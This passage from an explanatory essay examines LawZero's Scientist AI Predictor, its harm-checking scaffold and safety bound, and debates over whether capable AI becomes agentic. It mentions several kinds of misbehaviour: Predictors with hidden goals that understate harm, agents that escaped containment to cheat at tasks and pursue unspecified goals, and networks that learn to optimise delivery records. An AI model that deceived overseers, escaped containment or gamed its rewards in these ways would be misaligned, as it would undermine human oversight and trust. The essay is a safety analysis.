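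A simplified example shows what the formal version of this requirement excludes. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast of "right" between 25 and 75 percent makes itself true. A Predictor steering the marker towards 7 would push it right from both 3 and −3. But a world with left and right swapped would be just as likely, so consequence-invariance requires the push at −3 to be the mirror image of the push at 3. A Predictor that pushes right from 3 must therefore push left from −3, away from 7. The requirement does not exclude a Predictor that steers towards 0, however, because 0 is its own mirror image.

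The scaffold also checks each answer before releasing it. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55 percent chance of working, then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would be 1 percent without an answer, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (from 1:99 to 3:7). The scaffold withholds the answer because the logarithm of that factor exceeds a threshold.

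All this relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm. A Predictor with a hidden goal could underestimate the harm whenever that suited the goal. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by accuracy. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 50, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most 1 in 20,000.

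The proof takes only a few lines, so the main question is whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and that *R* is small because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor misses 100 warning signs with each of them. If each miss had an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of all 10,000 misses would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

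*R* depends heavily on whether the mistakes are independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 misses. If one Predictor in 1,000 had that belief, *R* would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors were ones that networks easily make. They also say that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice, though a search that found many dangerous Predictors would show that *R* is not small.

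So far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical. None of the papers summarised on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports results from a trained Scientist AI. One reports experiments on existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating the main components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million for the next stage. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems.

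### Does ability bring agency?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares doubts that very capable AI can do without something like desires. A system that organises a conference must cope if the venue floods or the main speaker cancels. If each setback sent it after a different aim, the conference would never happen. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, doing well at long tasks in an unpredictable world is more or less the same thing as wanting. He adds that the system may not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them desires for things like food and company, and they went on to invent birth control.

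Soares admits that the main claim is close to a tautology, which makes it hard to deny but limits what follows from it. The claim applies to whatever does the whole job. For example, conference organisers could ask a planning oracle for a new plan after every setback, and the organisers and the oracle together would keep returning to the same aim. It wouldn't follow that the oracle wanted the conference to happen.

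Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that agents have a competitive advantage because they collect data, money and influence and use them to collect more, which helps with almost any goal. He compares agents to cars. A car uses most of its energy to move itself, and the passenger only adds weight, but cars are still a better way to travel than conveyor belts between every pair of places. Kokotajlo expects developers who aim only for power and generality to end up with agents, and he thinks building a powerful nonagent would take ingenuity and a lot of resources. He also thinks people with AI tools wouldn't stay ahead of agents for long, because agents can use the same tools without waiting for a person.

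He presents this as a claim about how our world happens to be, and supports it mainly with analogies. It is also compatible with LawZero's project, since a Predictor without goals might be possible and still lose customers to agents that finish the job. LawZero's plan to sell its Predictor as a guardrail partly avoids this competition, because a guardrail becomes more useful as agents spread. The theorems about world models also leave open whether a non-agent can do an agent's work. They suggest that a general agent must contain a model of its world, but not that anything with such a model must be an agent.

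In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on the idea of an agent. They reserve real agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things, and call most "agentic AI" a facade. In their view, a language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and saying that it has beliefs or plans adds nothing to the mathematics. Describing models this way may also lead engineers to imitate human mental states when a simpler design would work better. One example is active inference, a theory in which a system's beliefs and preferences are written into its model of the world. They argue that this can take more computation than learning directly which actions work.

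This is useful engineering advice, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out planning in a language model, just as simple neurons don't rule it out in people. Gardner and Baulin also repeat the criticism that language models have no goals apart from their prompts. A year later, Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat at tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He uses words like "seek" only as shorthand for what training rewarded, but even in that sense the goals didn't come from the prompts. These incidents show that current training can produce such goals, but not that a system trained in another way, such as the Predictor, would develop goals as it became more capable.

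### The route finder and the thermostat

Gardner and Baulin define a non-agentic system as a tool that doesn't give the *impression* of agency. By that standard, a system could change category without any change in what it computes. Google Maps searches possible routes, predicts how long each would take, and picks the fastest. Most people would call it a tool. A thermostat does something much simpler, but people more readily say it "wants" the room warmer.

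Suppose someone puts the thermostat's rule on a website. A visitor types in her room's temperature and the setting she wants, and the page displays "heating on" or "heating off". The page does the same computation as the thermostat, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Conversely, the route finder might count as an agent if engineers connected it to the controls of a driverless car.

| | Predicts and compares the results of options | Gets its readings without a person | Acts without a person |
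|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on the wall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat website | No | No | No |
| Route finder on a website | Yes | Traffic only | No |
| Route finder that steers a car | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a system seems like an agent depends a good deal on whether its output acts on the world and the results come back as input. How much it plans is a separate matter. The system in the last row seems most like an agent because it has both feedback and planning.

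A route finder on a phone falls between the last two rows. It tracks the car's position and works out a new route if the driver misses a turn. If she follows every instruction, the car moves just as it would if the route finder were steering. But she can stop for coffee or choose a new destination, and the route finder will adjust without doing anything to stop her.

But the route-finding website must lack more than a connection to the world, because a paralysed woman who works out the quickest way to the sea is still an agent even if she can't tell anyone about it. She wants to go there, whereas the website has a destination only when somebody types one in.

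### A predictor in a loop

Suppose a ten-line program has to get a parcel to Leeds by Friday. It queries a system like LawZero's Predictor for the probability that the parcel will arrive in time by each method. The estimates are 0.9 for the train, 0.7 for the van and 0.4 for the post, so the program books the train. An hour later it queries the system again. A strike has cut the estimate for the train to 0.1, so the program switches to the van.

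The Predictor only estimated probabilities, and the program only picked the largest of three numbers. Together they observed, forecast, chose, acted and adjusted, so by Soares's standard the pair wants the parcel to arrive. If someone changed one word of the program so that it picked the smallest number, the pair would work just as persistently to make the parcel late, though the Predictor would give the same answers. The Predictor provides the knowledge and the program provides the goal, so the agent is the two working together.

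LawZero's own scaffold is a small example. It uses the Predictor to estimate what would happen if an answer were released or withheld, then chooses between the two. Bengio and colleagues accept that this part of the system responds to consequences. They want to keep any agency in code that people can read. They would let the scaffold search databases or run simulations, but only to improve the Predictor's answer to the current question. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also hopes to use the Predictor as a foundation for safe agents, though the safety argument doesn't yet cover them. That argument would no longer apply at all if developers trained the Predictor on the results of its own actions.

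Such training would put the goal in the network's weights as well as in the program around it. Anyone can read the parcel program and see what it is for. But if developers rewarded a network for each parcel that arrived on time, it might learn to aim for on-time delivery, or for records showing on-time delivery. The network would keep that aim when somebody else put it into another loop for another purpose. The new system could then have a goal its owner didn't know about, in addition to the one its owner wrote down.
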